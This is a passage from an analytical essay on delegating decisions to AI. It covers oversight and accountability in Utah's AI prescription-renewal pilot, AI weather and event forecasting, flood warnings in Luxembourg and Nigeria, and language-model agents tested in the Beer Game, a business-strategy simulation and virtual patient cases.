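### Grisogono's three reasons for keeping people

Grisogono argues for keeping people in the decision partly because they have to build trust in an AI system by working with it. Utah's pilot follows this pattern. According to Healthesystems, doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before they go out and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards.

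This reason justifies a trial period, but the rarer the dangerous cases are, the longer the trial must last. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if 250 cases pass without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3 in 250, or 1.2 per cent. A pharmacy can collect 250 cases quickly, but a dam with two flood days a year would need 125 years. The authority could test the software on past and simulated floods instead, but those tests would miss situations nobody thought to simulate, and the authority would have to reassess the software after each major update.

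Her second reason is that the people who do the work now have unwritten knowledge. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives Straight Arrow News an example. A patient who comes in for a renewal mentions a headache or a rash, and the clinician works out whether the drug is causing it. Meehl would answer that the clinician should record the rash and let the formula weigh it. That works less well for tacit knowledge like the levee inspector's, which people gain by doing the work. Even if an AI system absorbed all of it, once people stopped doing the work, nobody would learn what became important when the river or the town next changed.

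Her third reason, that people may not want to be excluded, holds no matter how accurate the software is. In Utah, the head of the medical licensing board told KSL that he and his colleagues had learned of the program from the news, and 11 board members later asked the state to halt it. They cited risks to patients, though doctors also have a professional interest in who may prescribe. A patient who chooses the chatbot over an appointment is hardly excluded, but a farmer doesn't choose to have the software flood his field. Residents could still let the software control the gates and have a say by voting on which land to protect and when to withdraw the software.

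### Who answers for the decision

Another objection to delegation is that someone must answer for a decision that harms people, and software cannot. Doctronic's response is a malpractice insurance policy that covers its AI. According to IT Brief UK, the company says this gives the system the same legal responsibility as a doctor who prescribes. Insurance can compensate an injured patient, but it doesn't replace the other ways doctors are held accountable. A doctor who makes a bad mistake may also have to explain it to a licensing board and can lose the right to practise.

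Supporters of delegation can reply that a person's signature often provides little accountability either. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes officials who "rubber stamp" a computer's decision because they lack the time, context or skills to judge it, and others who follow its advice to reduce their own responsibility. *Humanwashing* says the phrase "human in the loop" is so vague that it is almost meaningless. If an operator approves everything the software recommends, blaming the operator for a flood only protects whoever chose the software.

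Responsibility could instead rest with the people who decide to delegate, provided they understand the system and have the power to stop it. Utah's program shows how hard that can be to arrange. KSL reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee it is a doctor, and that state and federal regulators may both have a claim to supervise it. For a dam, the authority's director could answer for the choice of software, its testing and its failures. If the software flooded a family's home to save the city, the family would also want to know who decided that the city mattered more, and would need to be able to question that person and vote them out.

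## Whether better forecasts lead to better action

Many of the hopes for AI depend on better forecasts. If human limits are the main obstacle, as Grisogono argues, people who can foresee a flood sooner and more clearly should suffer less from it. But even an excellent forecast may change very little if institutions determine how quickly things change, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. AI has recently made some forecasts much better. However, most of the evidence on how people respond to forecasts comes from floods, and much of it involves forecasting systems older than the new AI models.

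### Hurricane tracks and strength

The US National Hurricane Center compares its forecasts with the path each storm took. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025, the first season in which the center used AI weather models in its daily work. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual positions of a storm's center, in nautical miles (one is 1.85 km).

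| Forecast | Atlantic, three days ahead | Atlantic, five days ahead | Eastern Pacific, three days ahead | Eastern Pacific, five days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's AI model | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Official forecast | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| European physics-based model | 102.7 | 174.5 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| American physics-based model | 128.6 | 362.3 | 78.2 | 159.1 |
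| Baseline | 293.5 | 428.8 | 230.9 | 403.7 |

The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the present state of the atmosphere. Forecasters use it to calculate skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on the baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

DeepMind's three-day forecasts in the Atlantic have a skill of 100 × (293.5 − 66.5) / 293.5, or 77 per cent. The official forecast scores 72 per cent and the American model 56 per cent. Skill is a fairer measure than distance for comparing seasons, because a year of erratic storms usually makes the baseline worse too.

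DeepMind's model lost its lead at five days in the Atlantic, though that comparison covers only 59 forecasts. The figures also don't compare AI with unaided people, because the center's staff consult many models before writing the official forecast, and they began using AI models during 2025. AI is continuing an older trend. Errors in official Atlantic forecasts one to three days ahead fell by about 75 per cent over the past couple of decades, mostly before these models existed.

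A storm's strength is harder to predict than its position. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model and the official forecast both had an average error of 14.6 knots in maximum wind speed three days ahead. At five days, DeepMind's model was slightly worse, with an average error of 21.9 knots against 20.4. The official errors beyond two days were 41 to 50 per cent larger than the average of the previous five years, largely because many of the season's storms strengthened very quickly. Human forecasters still have an advantage with such storms. From 2023 to 2025, they detected more cases of rapid strengthening than the models they had at the time.

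DeepMind's lead in forecasting where storms will go grew in 2026, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Up to 6 September, its five-day track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30 per cent more accurate than the official forecasts, while its forecasts of strength were about as accurate as the official ones. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, compiled these figures, which cover only part of the season.

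Forecasters treat the model as one source among several. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett explains that AI models make different kinds of errors from physics-based ones, so comparing them helps forecasters judge how uncertain a storm's path is. AI models also run so quickly that forecasters may soon have thousands of possible outcomes to compare. The 2025 track errors do not support Hogsett's claim that the official forecast is more skilful than any single model.

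The most accurate forecast is not always the easiest to act on, and human forecasters add a steadiness that these averages don't measure. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track error overall, but its predicted path jumped back and forth from one run to the next. The official path moved steadily east. The center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness, because a mayor can't order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again every six hours.

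### Politics, business and epidemics

AI has also become good at predicting events that depend on people. Metaculus, a website for forecasting public events, runs a four-month contest called the Metaculus Cup. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won it for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship, and how much oil would cost. The winning system's developer says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The system beat hundreds of entrants, but they were not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

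Metaculus had made a stricter comparison in the spring of 2026. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answered the same 99 questions, and the AI systems could not see the professionals' answers. The AI team scored −1.25, where zero is a tie and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result doesn't show which side was better. An AI team had clearly lost in the second quarter of 2025, with a score of −20.03. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI system in the 2026 comparison, so the AI team owed some of its success to combining several forecasts.

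In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports this result but compares AI's recent tournament successes to exhibition matches. Its author works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, so his caution runs against his own interest. He suspects the real difficulty may be working out how to use accurate forecasts.

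Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. A forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. For questions about the next few months, the on-demand service that Forethought sketched in early 2026 nearly exists. The cup did not test forecasts several years ahead, which matter more to someone planning a levee.

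Decisions also require conditional forecasts. A mayor needs to know how many homes will flood if the dam releases water tonight, and how many if it does not. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think AI systems have improved since then but the best people are still ahead.

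An accurate forecast of what will follow an action can still mislead people about whether to take it. Dam operators release water early mainly when they expect a large flood, so early releases will tend to come before bad floods even if they reduce the damage. A forecaster who learned only from that pattern would advise against them. Decision-makers need to know what the release itself causes, and a good record on ordinary forecasting questions does not show that an AI system can work that out.

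The first customers for AI forecasts have been organizations that can act alone. Preseen's co-founder told Hürriyet Daily News, in *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that hedge funds are the quickest buyers because they can move fast if they expect to make money. Another startup, Mantic, has worked for the British government. A fund can trade on its own authority, but a government often needs several bodies to agree before it can act.

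### Luxembourg in July 2021

The floods of July 2021 show how much can depend on that agreement. In Luxembourg, they affected more than 6,500 homes and caused over €145 million in insured damage, making them the country's costliest disaster. *Signals without action* (Da Costa, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs what the authorities knew and when. The case is a test of what officials do with several days' notice, not of AI, because the forecasts came mainly from physics-based models.

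One of the clearest signals came from an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. From 7 July, a week before the flood, some of these forecasts predicted more than 50 mm of rain. On 11 July, an index of how unusual the ensemble was for the place and season reached 0.8, which counts as a very strong signal of extreme rain. The table shows why this and other signals did not lead to an earlier red alert.

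| Signal | Who had it | Why it did not lead to a red alert |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble forecasts of extreme rain, from 7 July | MeteoLux (the weather service) and the water administration | The rules for raising an alert did not use probabilities |
| European flood alerts for rivers in neighbouring areas, from 10 July | The water administration | Luxembourg's rivers did not meet the European system's criteria, which included a minimum drainage area of 2,000 km² |
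| Rainfall above the red-alert level at other weather stations, on 14–15 July | The agricultural administration, which runs more than 35 stations | Only the station at Findel airport counted |
| Rising rivers, from 13 July | The water administration | In practice, a red flood alert required a river to have reached the alert level already |

Different bodies were also responsible for warning and response. MeteoLux issued rain warnings and the water administration issued flood warnings, but neither could activate the emergency plans. After a red alert, the High Commissioner for National Protection assessed whether the country needed a crisis unit to coordinate its ministries, police, army and rescue services. The prime minister then decided whether to convene one. Flooding began in the early hours of 14 July. The water administration issued its red alert late that afternoon, and the crisis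 unit first met at midnight, more than six hours later. A planned alert to people's phones never went out because a security certificate had expired.

The evening before the flood, the national television news reported that foreign weather services were talking about 100 litres of rain per square metre (100 mm), but that Luxembourg's warnings were still only yellow. That much rain is well above the red-alert level. Anyone who relied on the official colour would have been less alarmed by the foreign forecasts than they should have been.

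Under these rules, even a perfect forecast would have achieved little. The airport station recorded 74.2 mm on 14 July, its highest daily total since 1947, but a red rain alert required more than 80 mm in 24 hours or 45 mm in six hours. A perfect forecast for the airport would therefore have justified only an orange alert. Another station about 12 km away recorded 105.8 mm, but that reading did not count. No forecast could have triggered the red flood alert while officials were waiting for the river to rise.

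Waiting for certainty is expensive when precautions cost much less than the damage they prevent. Suppose that clearing campsites and moving equipment costs €1 million and prevents €10 million of damage if a flood comes. Acting then saves money, on average, whenever the chance of a flood is above 10 per cent. An ensemble forecast can supply that probability, but an official whose rules recognize only a single predicted amount cannot use it.

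The forecasts may still be partly to blame. The index covered an area about three times the size of Luxembourg, so it could not show which valleys to evacuate, and a single flood cannot show how often a reading of 0.8 is followed by a harmless storm. Da Costa and colleagues worked from public records, without access to officials' private discussions, and did not study how residents would have responded to an earlier alert. Neighbouring countries issued red alerts on 13 July, yet more than 180 people died in Germany, where over a third of surveyed residents said they had received no warning.

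### Cash before the flood in Nigeria

A project in Kogi, a state in central Nigeria, tried to decide in advance who would act and with what money. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) describes how the charity used AI flood forecasts to pay people before the water peaked. In May 2024, the charity chose six districts using Google's flood records, local advice and poverty data. About 38,000 people signed up by phone, and staff confirmed by phone and in person that about 4,600 of them lived there.

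Google's Flood Hub made the river forecasts, and a specialist firm turned them into maps of the land that would flood. When the maps showed that at least 20 per cent of a community's area would be under water, GiveDirectly paid each confirmed recipient $105. Residents also reported water levels every day, which caught some early floods that the AI forecasts might have missed.

GiveDirectly paid 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October, at least two weeks before the flood peaked on 21 October. Another 1,400 had to wait for identity checks and received their money on 24 October, three days after the peak. The charity says in its summary that it paid all 4,600 before the peak, but its dates contradict this. Even with an accurate forecast and the money ready, administration delayed help for nearly a third of recipients.

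People used the first payment to build bamboo rafts for their crops, stock up on food and medicine, and move children and older relatives to higher ground. They received a second payment of $210 after the flood. GiveDirectly reports that the share of recipients facing food shortages then fell from 97 to 7 per cent and that median weekly income rose from 4,500 to 10,000 naira. Even so, 63 per cent had lost farm output and 51 per cent had damaged homes.

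These results come from GiveDirectly itself, which reports no comparison group. The two payments together came to $315, about two years' income for someone earning 4,500 naira (about $3) a week. Such a large sum would probably have helped whenever it arrived, so the figures do not measure how much the forecast contributed.

An earlier experiment in northeast Nigeria isolated the effect of when households receive cash. *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* compares 725 randomly chosen households that received cash when data on flood risk crossed a threshold with 725 that received the same amount after the flood. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organization, ran the project in 2022 with the International Food Policy Research Institute, which analysed the data. According to the IRC, Google's charitable arm paid for the project and later funded the IRC and GiveDirectly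 to expand such work.

CGIAR's *Acting before disaster strikes* reports that households that received the money early took more precautions, invested more in productive assets and resorted less to harmful ways of coping. This is the best evidence in either project that acting on a forecast helps. But the IRC says in *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners* that the comparison group's money arrived in early November, about two months late, and the final survey took place in early to mid-December. Those households had only about five weeks to invest the money before the survey, which may exaggerate the benefit of early payment. Some may also have had more cash left for food, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was.

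The experiment also did not compare a better forecast with a worse one. The Star's *Armed with AI and cash, Nigerian farmers act before floods* (2024) reports that in Adamawa, a northeastern state, the IRC used forecasts from the European Union's flood-awareness system and information from Nigerian agencies. More than half of the farmers who received cash there said they used it to harvest early, move their grain stores out of the flood's path and stockpile food. Existing forecasts were good enough for farmers to take these steps once they had the money.

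### Warnings that people cannot use

Without such money, people in Kogi often hear a warning and can do little about it. *From early warnings to anticipatory action* (Pelumi and Ogunwumi, 2026) describes a woman who heard a flood alert on the radio in 2025, moved her belongings higher and tied her goats closer to home. The flood still took her farm and cut off the only road out. Many households in the state receive warnings and take the risk seriously, but lack the money, transport or clear options to protect themselves.

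*Strengthening Early Warning Systems for All* (Tozier de la Poterie, Villatoro and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies from 14 countries and found the same pattern in "last-mile" communities, which are remote, marginalized or otherwise hard to reach. When the systems failed, warnings usually existed, but they arrived late, used technical language or did not say what to do. Some people ignored them because they could not afford to stop working. People most often heard warnings by word of mouth through community leaders, yet official systems rarely made planned use of this channel.

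The studies looked for barriers in places where warnings were likely to face them, so they cannot show how often warnings fail elsewhere. Some of the barriers lay in the forecasts themselves. Forecasts rarely described what would happen in a particular place or to a particular livelihood, and false alarms made people trust later warnings less. AI that produced more accurate local forecasts could therefore make people more willing to act. The studies' recommendations suggest such AI would work best alongside local knowledge, which can be more detailed than a scientific forecast.

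### How much of the gap forecasts could close

No study has measured how much of the gap between the protection people get and the protection they could get comes from poor forecasts. That share depends on how good the forecasts already are, as an invented example shows. Suppose people act in time on 30 per cent of the floods they have useful notice of. The table shows how many floods in 100 would lead to timely action if forecasts gave useful notice of 80, as on a large, well-monitored river, or of only 20.

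| | Notice of 80 floods in 100 | Notice of 20 floods in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 24 | 6 |
| With perfect forecasts | 30 | 30 |
| With the same forecasts, but timely action on 90% of them | 72 | 18 |
| With both | 90 | 90 |

On the well-monitored river, perfect forecasts alone would close 6 of the 76 points between the present result and timely action on every flood, or about 8 per cent of the gap. Better arrangements for acting would close 48 points, or 63 per cent. Where forecasts are now poor, perfecting them would help more than better arrangements, closing 26 per cent of the gap compared with 13 per cent.

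Luxembourg and the Nigerian projects look more like the first column, because useful notice came days or weeks ahead. For large river floods of this kind, better forecasts alone would probably close well under a quarter of the gap. This estimate rests on a few cases, and the share could be higher if more accurate forecasts also made officials and residents readier to act. The second column better describes sudden local floods, rivers without gauges and perhaps hurricanes that strengthen overnight. In those cases, AI forecasts could make a large difference, but only if somebody has the authority and the means to respond.

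A trial could measure this by varying the forecasts and the arrangements separately. Researchers would randomly assign flood-prone communities to four groups. One would keep its existing forecasts and arrangements, one would get AI forecasts, one would get prearranged action and one would get both. Prearranged action would mean cash before the flood, a fixed trigger and a named official with authority to order an evacuation. The two groups without prearranged action would receive the same cash promptly after the flood, so that the trial did not merely measure the benefit of having more money.

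Because one flood can hit many neighbouring villages, the researchers would have to assign whole stretches of river and follow them for several years. Evaluators with no stake in the forecasts or the payments would count deaths, lost crops, damaged homes and the cost of false alarms. If AI forecasts greatly reduced losses even under the existing arrangements, that would support the view that information is the main limit. If they helped only where action had been arranged in advance, the critics would be right that forecasts are not enough, but AI would still be worth paying for once those arrangements existed. The evidence so far makes the second result more likely for large rivers.

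Nobody can randomly assign emergency laws to countries, but a government could test its rules on past storms. Officials would receive archived forecasts one day at a time, without knowing which storms had caused floods, and decide when to issue alerts. They would do this first under the current rules and then, with a different set of storms, under rules that allowed them to act on probabilities. Luxembourg could use this test to find out how many hours of warning it would gain and how many false alarms it would have to accept.

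## Whether AI can manage systems with delays and feedback

To keep a system under control, the person in charge needs a good forecast and also has to remember which actions have yet to take effect. Many of Dörner's subjects ruined their simulated worlds partly because they failed to do this. Researchers have now put language models in charge of simulated supply chains, companies and patients. The best setups do better than most people, but some models make the same mistakes as people, and the same model can do well in one attempt and badly in the next.

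### The Beer Game

The Beer Game is a microworld that management schools have used since the 1960s. Four players run a supply chain of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next stage up, and the factory decides how many to brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk to one another. Their shared goal is to minimize the chain's total cost.

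*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in the game. In its version, an order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case a player owes but cannot deliver costs $1. Customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that.

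Suppose a retailer wants to keep 12 cases of beer in stock and the wholesaler always delivers in full. A forgetful retailer orders enough to replace the week's sales, plus any shortfall from the 12, and ignores the beer already on its way. A careful retailer counts that beer too.

| Week | Customers buy | Forgetful: beer arriving | Forgetful: stock left | Forgetful: new order | Careful: stock left | Careful: new order |
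|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 20 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

In week 5, the forgetful retailer is 4 cases short and orders 4 extra. The extra cases cannot arrive before week 8, so the shelf is emptier in week 6, and the retailer orders those 4 again, plus 4 more. By week 8, the retailer has ordered 32 extra cases to cover a shortage that never exceeded 12. From week 10, the retailer orders nothing for four weeks, and the shelf is empty again by the end of week 16.

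The careful retailer works out in week 5 that the next two deliveries will also be 4 cases each, because they were ordered before sales rose. Stock will fall by 12 cases whatever the retailer does. One order of 20 cases covers a week's sales of 8 and replaces the lost 12, and 8 a week is enough after that. The retailer has to guess that customers will keep buying 8 cases a week, but a wrong guess would matter less than ordering the same beer three times.

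### The bullwhip effect

The forgetful retailer's mistake gets worse further up the chain. Suppose the other three players also start with 12 cases and follow the same rule. Customers buy 4 more cases than before, so the retailer orders 8 more. The wholesaler sees that increase a week later and orders 16 more, the distributor orders 32 more, and the factory brews 64 more. In their first response, the four players order or brew 12, 20, 36 and 68 cases, although customers want only 8.

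This growth in the swings from customer to factory is called the bullwhip effect. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of AI systems as inventory managers, measures it by dividing the variability of demand at one stage by the variability at the stage below. A ratio above 1 means the swings are growing.

Some of the effect is reasonable, since even the careful retailer ordered 20 cases once. Companies also cause it by ordering in bulk or stocking up when prices are low. But Long and colleagues cite experiments in which the effect persisted after researchers removed such causes. The researchers traced it partly to players who gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received.

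### AI agents against student teams

Long and colleagues gave each of the four roles to an AI agent, ran each setup 30 times, and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 cohorts. In the best setup, the agents' costs averaged $652 over 20 weeks, 80 per cent below the students' average of $3,207. The paper cites earlier research in which experienced managers did about as well as students in this game.

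A more serious problem is that a few teams with very high costs raised the students' average. Eleven teams' costs ranged from $695.50 to $8,784.50, and Long and colleagues excluded a twelfth team whose costs reached $208,920. The median team of the eleven spent $1,735, and the best AI setup spent 62 per cent less than that. This setup also did slightly better than the best student team, but the researchers had chosen it after trying many setups.

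Other models were less impressive. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with no special help, averaged $2,142, a third less than the student average, but seven of the eleven teams did better. Older models did much worse. GPT-4o mini averaged $7,093 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B averaged $11,743, between two and four times the student average. Microsoft's Phi-4 and one version of DeepSeek-R1 broke the ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

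The models may also have had an advantage that most students lack. Their instructions named the Beer Distribution Game, and their training data may have included descriptions of it, including the usual jump in customer demand from 4 to 8 cases.

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used a less predictable version, in which weekly demand was a random number from 0 to 8. Agents based on DeepSeek and GPT models, including GPT-5, still produced a bullwhip effect, and the variance of their orders (a measure of how widely they spread) rose by 74 to 82 per cent along the chain. However, their orders were steadier than people's, with a median variance between 12 and 23 for the four AI setups, compared with 20 and 31 in two studies of human players. The agents' orders became even steadier when they could see one another's stock and backlogs.

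Jiang and colleagues also tried a simple formula that adjusts orders to recent demand, and it produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. They saw this as a weakness because they wanted to imitate human behaviour. But for a company that wants steady orders, the result is a reason to compare AI agents with ordinary inventory software as well as with people.

### What improved the agents' results

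Long and colleagues tested whether a better model, a spending limit, shared data or different instructions would improve performance. The table gives average costs in dollars for the 20-week game.

| Model | No help | Spending limit | Current customer demand shared | Limit and shared demand | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | 4,383 | not listed | 3,956 |
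| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | 1,765 | 1,596 | 2,620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 | 1,559 | 1,063 | 1,758 |
| Qwen | 728 | 708 | 678 | 652 | 1,236 |

The choice of model affected costs most. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70 per cent, and costs were far lower still with Qwen, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The spending limit cut costs by 3 to 41 per cent, depending on the model. The limit stopped agents that had run out of beer from placing huge orders, so over-ordering did not spread up the chain.

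The researchers added a coordinating agent to share data. It could see the whole supply chain but placed no orders. When it shared that week's customer demand with the other agents, costs fell for every model. When it added five weeks of past demand and an analysis of the fluctuations, GPT-4o mini's costs fell much further, to $2,171, but the more advanced models did worse than with that week's demand alone. Sharing information about stock and incoming deliveries often made the bullwhip effect worse, although such information usually helps people.

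The reworded instructions told the agents to minimize a weighted average of the costs of backlogs and stock, instead of the total cost. This cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44 per cent. Long and colleagues' figures show that it raised costs by 22 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 70 per cent for Qwen, though they call the effect on advanced models negligible. Rewording the instructions can therefore undo much of the benefit of a better model.

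Long and colleagues credit the newer models' success to their ability to reason step by step. They call the winning model Qwen-3 4B in the text, which fits that explanation. But they list it in their detailed results as Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an earlier model that was not built for such reasoning. If the second name is right, the explanation is in doubt.

Newer models are not always better at this task either. In *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an AI system plays only the retailer, fixed formulas run the other stages, and demand jumps from 100 to 400 units. When told simply to reason step by step, DeepSeek-V3 had a cost of 25,400 and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a cost of 46,700. Of nine methods, having several AI agents discuss each order gave the lowest cost with DeepSeek-V3 but the highest with GPT-4.1. No people played this version, so there are no human results for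 comparison. The results suggest that a company would have to test the exact combination of model and method it planned to use.

### Identical games with different results

A company also needs to know how much the results vary. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can place a different order in the same situation. Long and colleagues found that these differences get larger from week to week and further up the supply chain, and they call this growth "agent bullwhip".

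Agent bullwhip concerns differences between games that start out identical, unlike the ordinary bullwhip effect, which concerns swings within one game. Suppose that in week 15 of four identical games, the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases, and the wholesaler orders 4, 8, 8 and 12. Both average 8 cases, but the variance is 0.5 for the retailer and 8 for the wholesaler, a 16-fold increase in one step up the supply chain.

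To find the cause, Long and colleagues had customers buy exactly 4 cases every week. The orders still varied, so the differences must have come from the agents' own decisions. The researchers then asked the model each question 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but this did not help. They concluded that the models lacked a sound ordering policy, because they overreacted to backlogs and neglected the beer already on its way, as the forgetful retailer does.

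A simplified mathematical model in the paper shows how small differences can become large ones. Each stage forecasts demand by giving the latest order a weight of *λ* and its previous forecast the remaining weight. It then orders enough for its stock and incoming beer to cover *θ* weeks of forecast demand. As a difference passes through a stage, its variance is multiplied by at least

*Γ* = 1 + 2*θλ* + 2*θ*²*λ*² / (2 − *λ*)

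If *λ* is 0.2 and *θ* is 3, this comes to 1 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.6. A random difference in the retailer's orders passes through three more stages, so its variance at the factory is at least 2.6³ (nearly 18) times as large. Variations in customer demand grow the same way. The model leaves out some features of the game, such as the rule that nobody can order a negative amount, so it explains the pattern but does not predict its exact size.

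### Further training and fixed limits

Two remedies worked. The spending limit capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand. The other remedy was further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and its developers strengthen the choices that lead to good results. Qwen played many games with random demand. After each batch, the training compared the costs that followed each decision with the costs that followed the same player's decision in the same week of the other games, and made the decisions followed by lower costs more likely. The table shows the results of 30 runs of a 25-week game. Qwen is the only model in the table that received either remedy.

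| Setup | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Costliest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Qwen | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Qwen with spending limit | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Qwen after further training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

Both remedies roughly halved the variation between runs, and further training also cut the average cost by 40 per cent. The training games did not include the standard jump from 4 to 8 cases, so the model had not memorized the right orders during this training.

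Student teams varied even more. In the 20-week game, the standard deviation of their costs was about 90 per cent of the average, even excluding the team that lost control completely. But those differences were between teams, and a company can keep a team that does well. An AI system that does well in one run may not do well in the next.

Each remedy needs something that a real supply chain may not have. The researchers could set the spending limit at twice total demand because they had set the demand themselves. A company has to estimate demand, and a limit set too low would stop the agents from responding to a real surge. The successful training used one model for all four roles, so it learned from the costs of every stage. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's costs alone, the chain performed worse than with no further training. Separate companies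 often have reasons to keep their costs secret, so they may have only the less effective method available.

### Investing in a new product

A business strategy may not show results until years after the company has spent the money. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 language models on Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation. The player runs a battery company for eight rounds and divides its research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80 per cent of revenue at the start, and a new one. Money spent on the new technology lowers profits now and may raise sales later. The researchers disguised the names in the simulation so that the models could not rely on training data about it.

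The researchers compared the models with 249 MBA students at a leading American business school. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. Larger and newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below that average. They earned high profits from the old technology but invested too little in the new one. These models were generally better than their predecessors on science and mathematics tests, but that progress did not carry over to this test. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

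The ranking also depends on the scoring. According to *BBB Benchmark*, the project's website, the score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final sales of the new technology, after putting each on a common scale. If one model scored 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 on these measures and another scored 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, the second would rank higher, by 0.73 to 0.57. If profit instead counted for two-thirds and the other measures for a sixth each, the first would rank higher, by 0.78 to 0.72. Allen and McDonald's choice of weights is reasonable for a company that hopes to survive a change in technology, but what looks like a failure to plan ahead might suit an owner who wanted cash now.

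Yang and colleagues included two more business tasks. In one, an AI system plays a consultant who must ask the right questions in an interview to uncover facts about a client's problem. In the other, it plans a consulting firm's staff, projects and level of risk, and cannot correct the plan once a simulation starts running it. The best method for the interviews was rarely the best for the planning, and good results on ordinary financial questions did not guarantee good results on either task. People helped check the scoring of the interviews, but none did the tasks themselves.

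### Treating a patient whose condition is changing

Doctors in an emergency room also have to act before they have all the facts, and waiting for a test can harm the patient. For example, someone bleeding inside the skull may need surgery too soon to wait half an hour for a heart scan. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, studied whether an AI agent could handle such choices. Their agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, treated virtual patients in a simulation that medical schools use for training. The agent could question the patient, listen to the lungs, order tests and give drugs. Test results took time to arrive, and the patient could get worse in the meantime.

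The study covered four cases: low blood sugar at home, and pneumonia, a stroke and heart failure in an emergency room. The researchers compared the agent with more than 14,000 attempts by medical students and with one experienced emergency physician. The agent stabilized patients and completed cases at least as often as the students, and was much faster. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as the students'. It ordered the most informative tests early, and when it was very confident of a diagnosis, it was usually right.

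The agent also talked to patients less than the students and the physician did. It tended to order more tests than the physician, according to *New White Paper*, a summary by the Mack Institute, the research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School that supported the study. The researchers do not think their results justify using AI without supervision, but suggest it could give doctors a second opinion.

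Ordering extra tests is a smaller fault in this simulation than it would be in a hospital, because each case has only one patient. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* proposes a tougher test in which patients compete for the same equipment and staff. A scan that helps one patient a little may then delay a scan for another who needs it more. The simulator would also create several emergencies at once and make some of the hospital's systems fail. An agent that did well in it would have managed a small complex system in addition to treating individual patients.

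### Fixed goals and known rules

In all of these tests, success was defined before the AI system started. The Beer Game has a price for every case of beer, the strategy simulation has a scoring formula, and the medical cases have a correct diagnosis. The rules were also fixed. A retailer in the Beer Game cannot change its prices or find another wholesaler, and its customers never buy elsewhere. The tests therefore show that AI can manage some complex problems, but not that it can manage wicked ones. Dörner's Moro simulation came closer to a wicked problem because its instructions left the goal vague.

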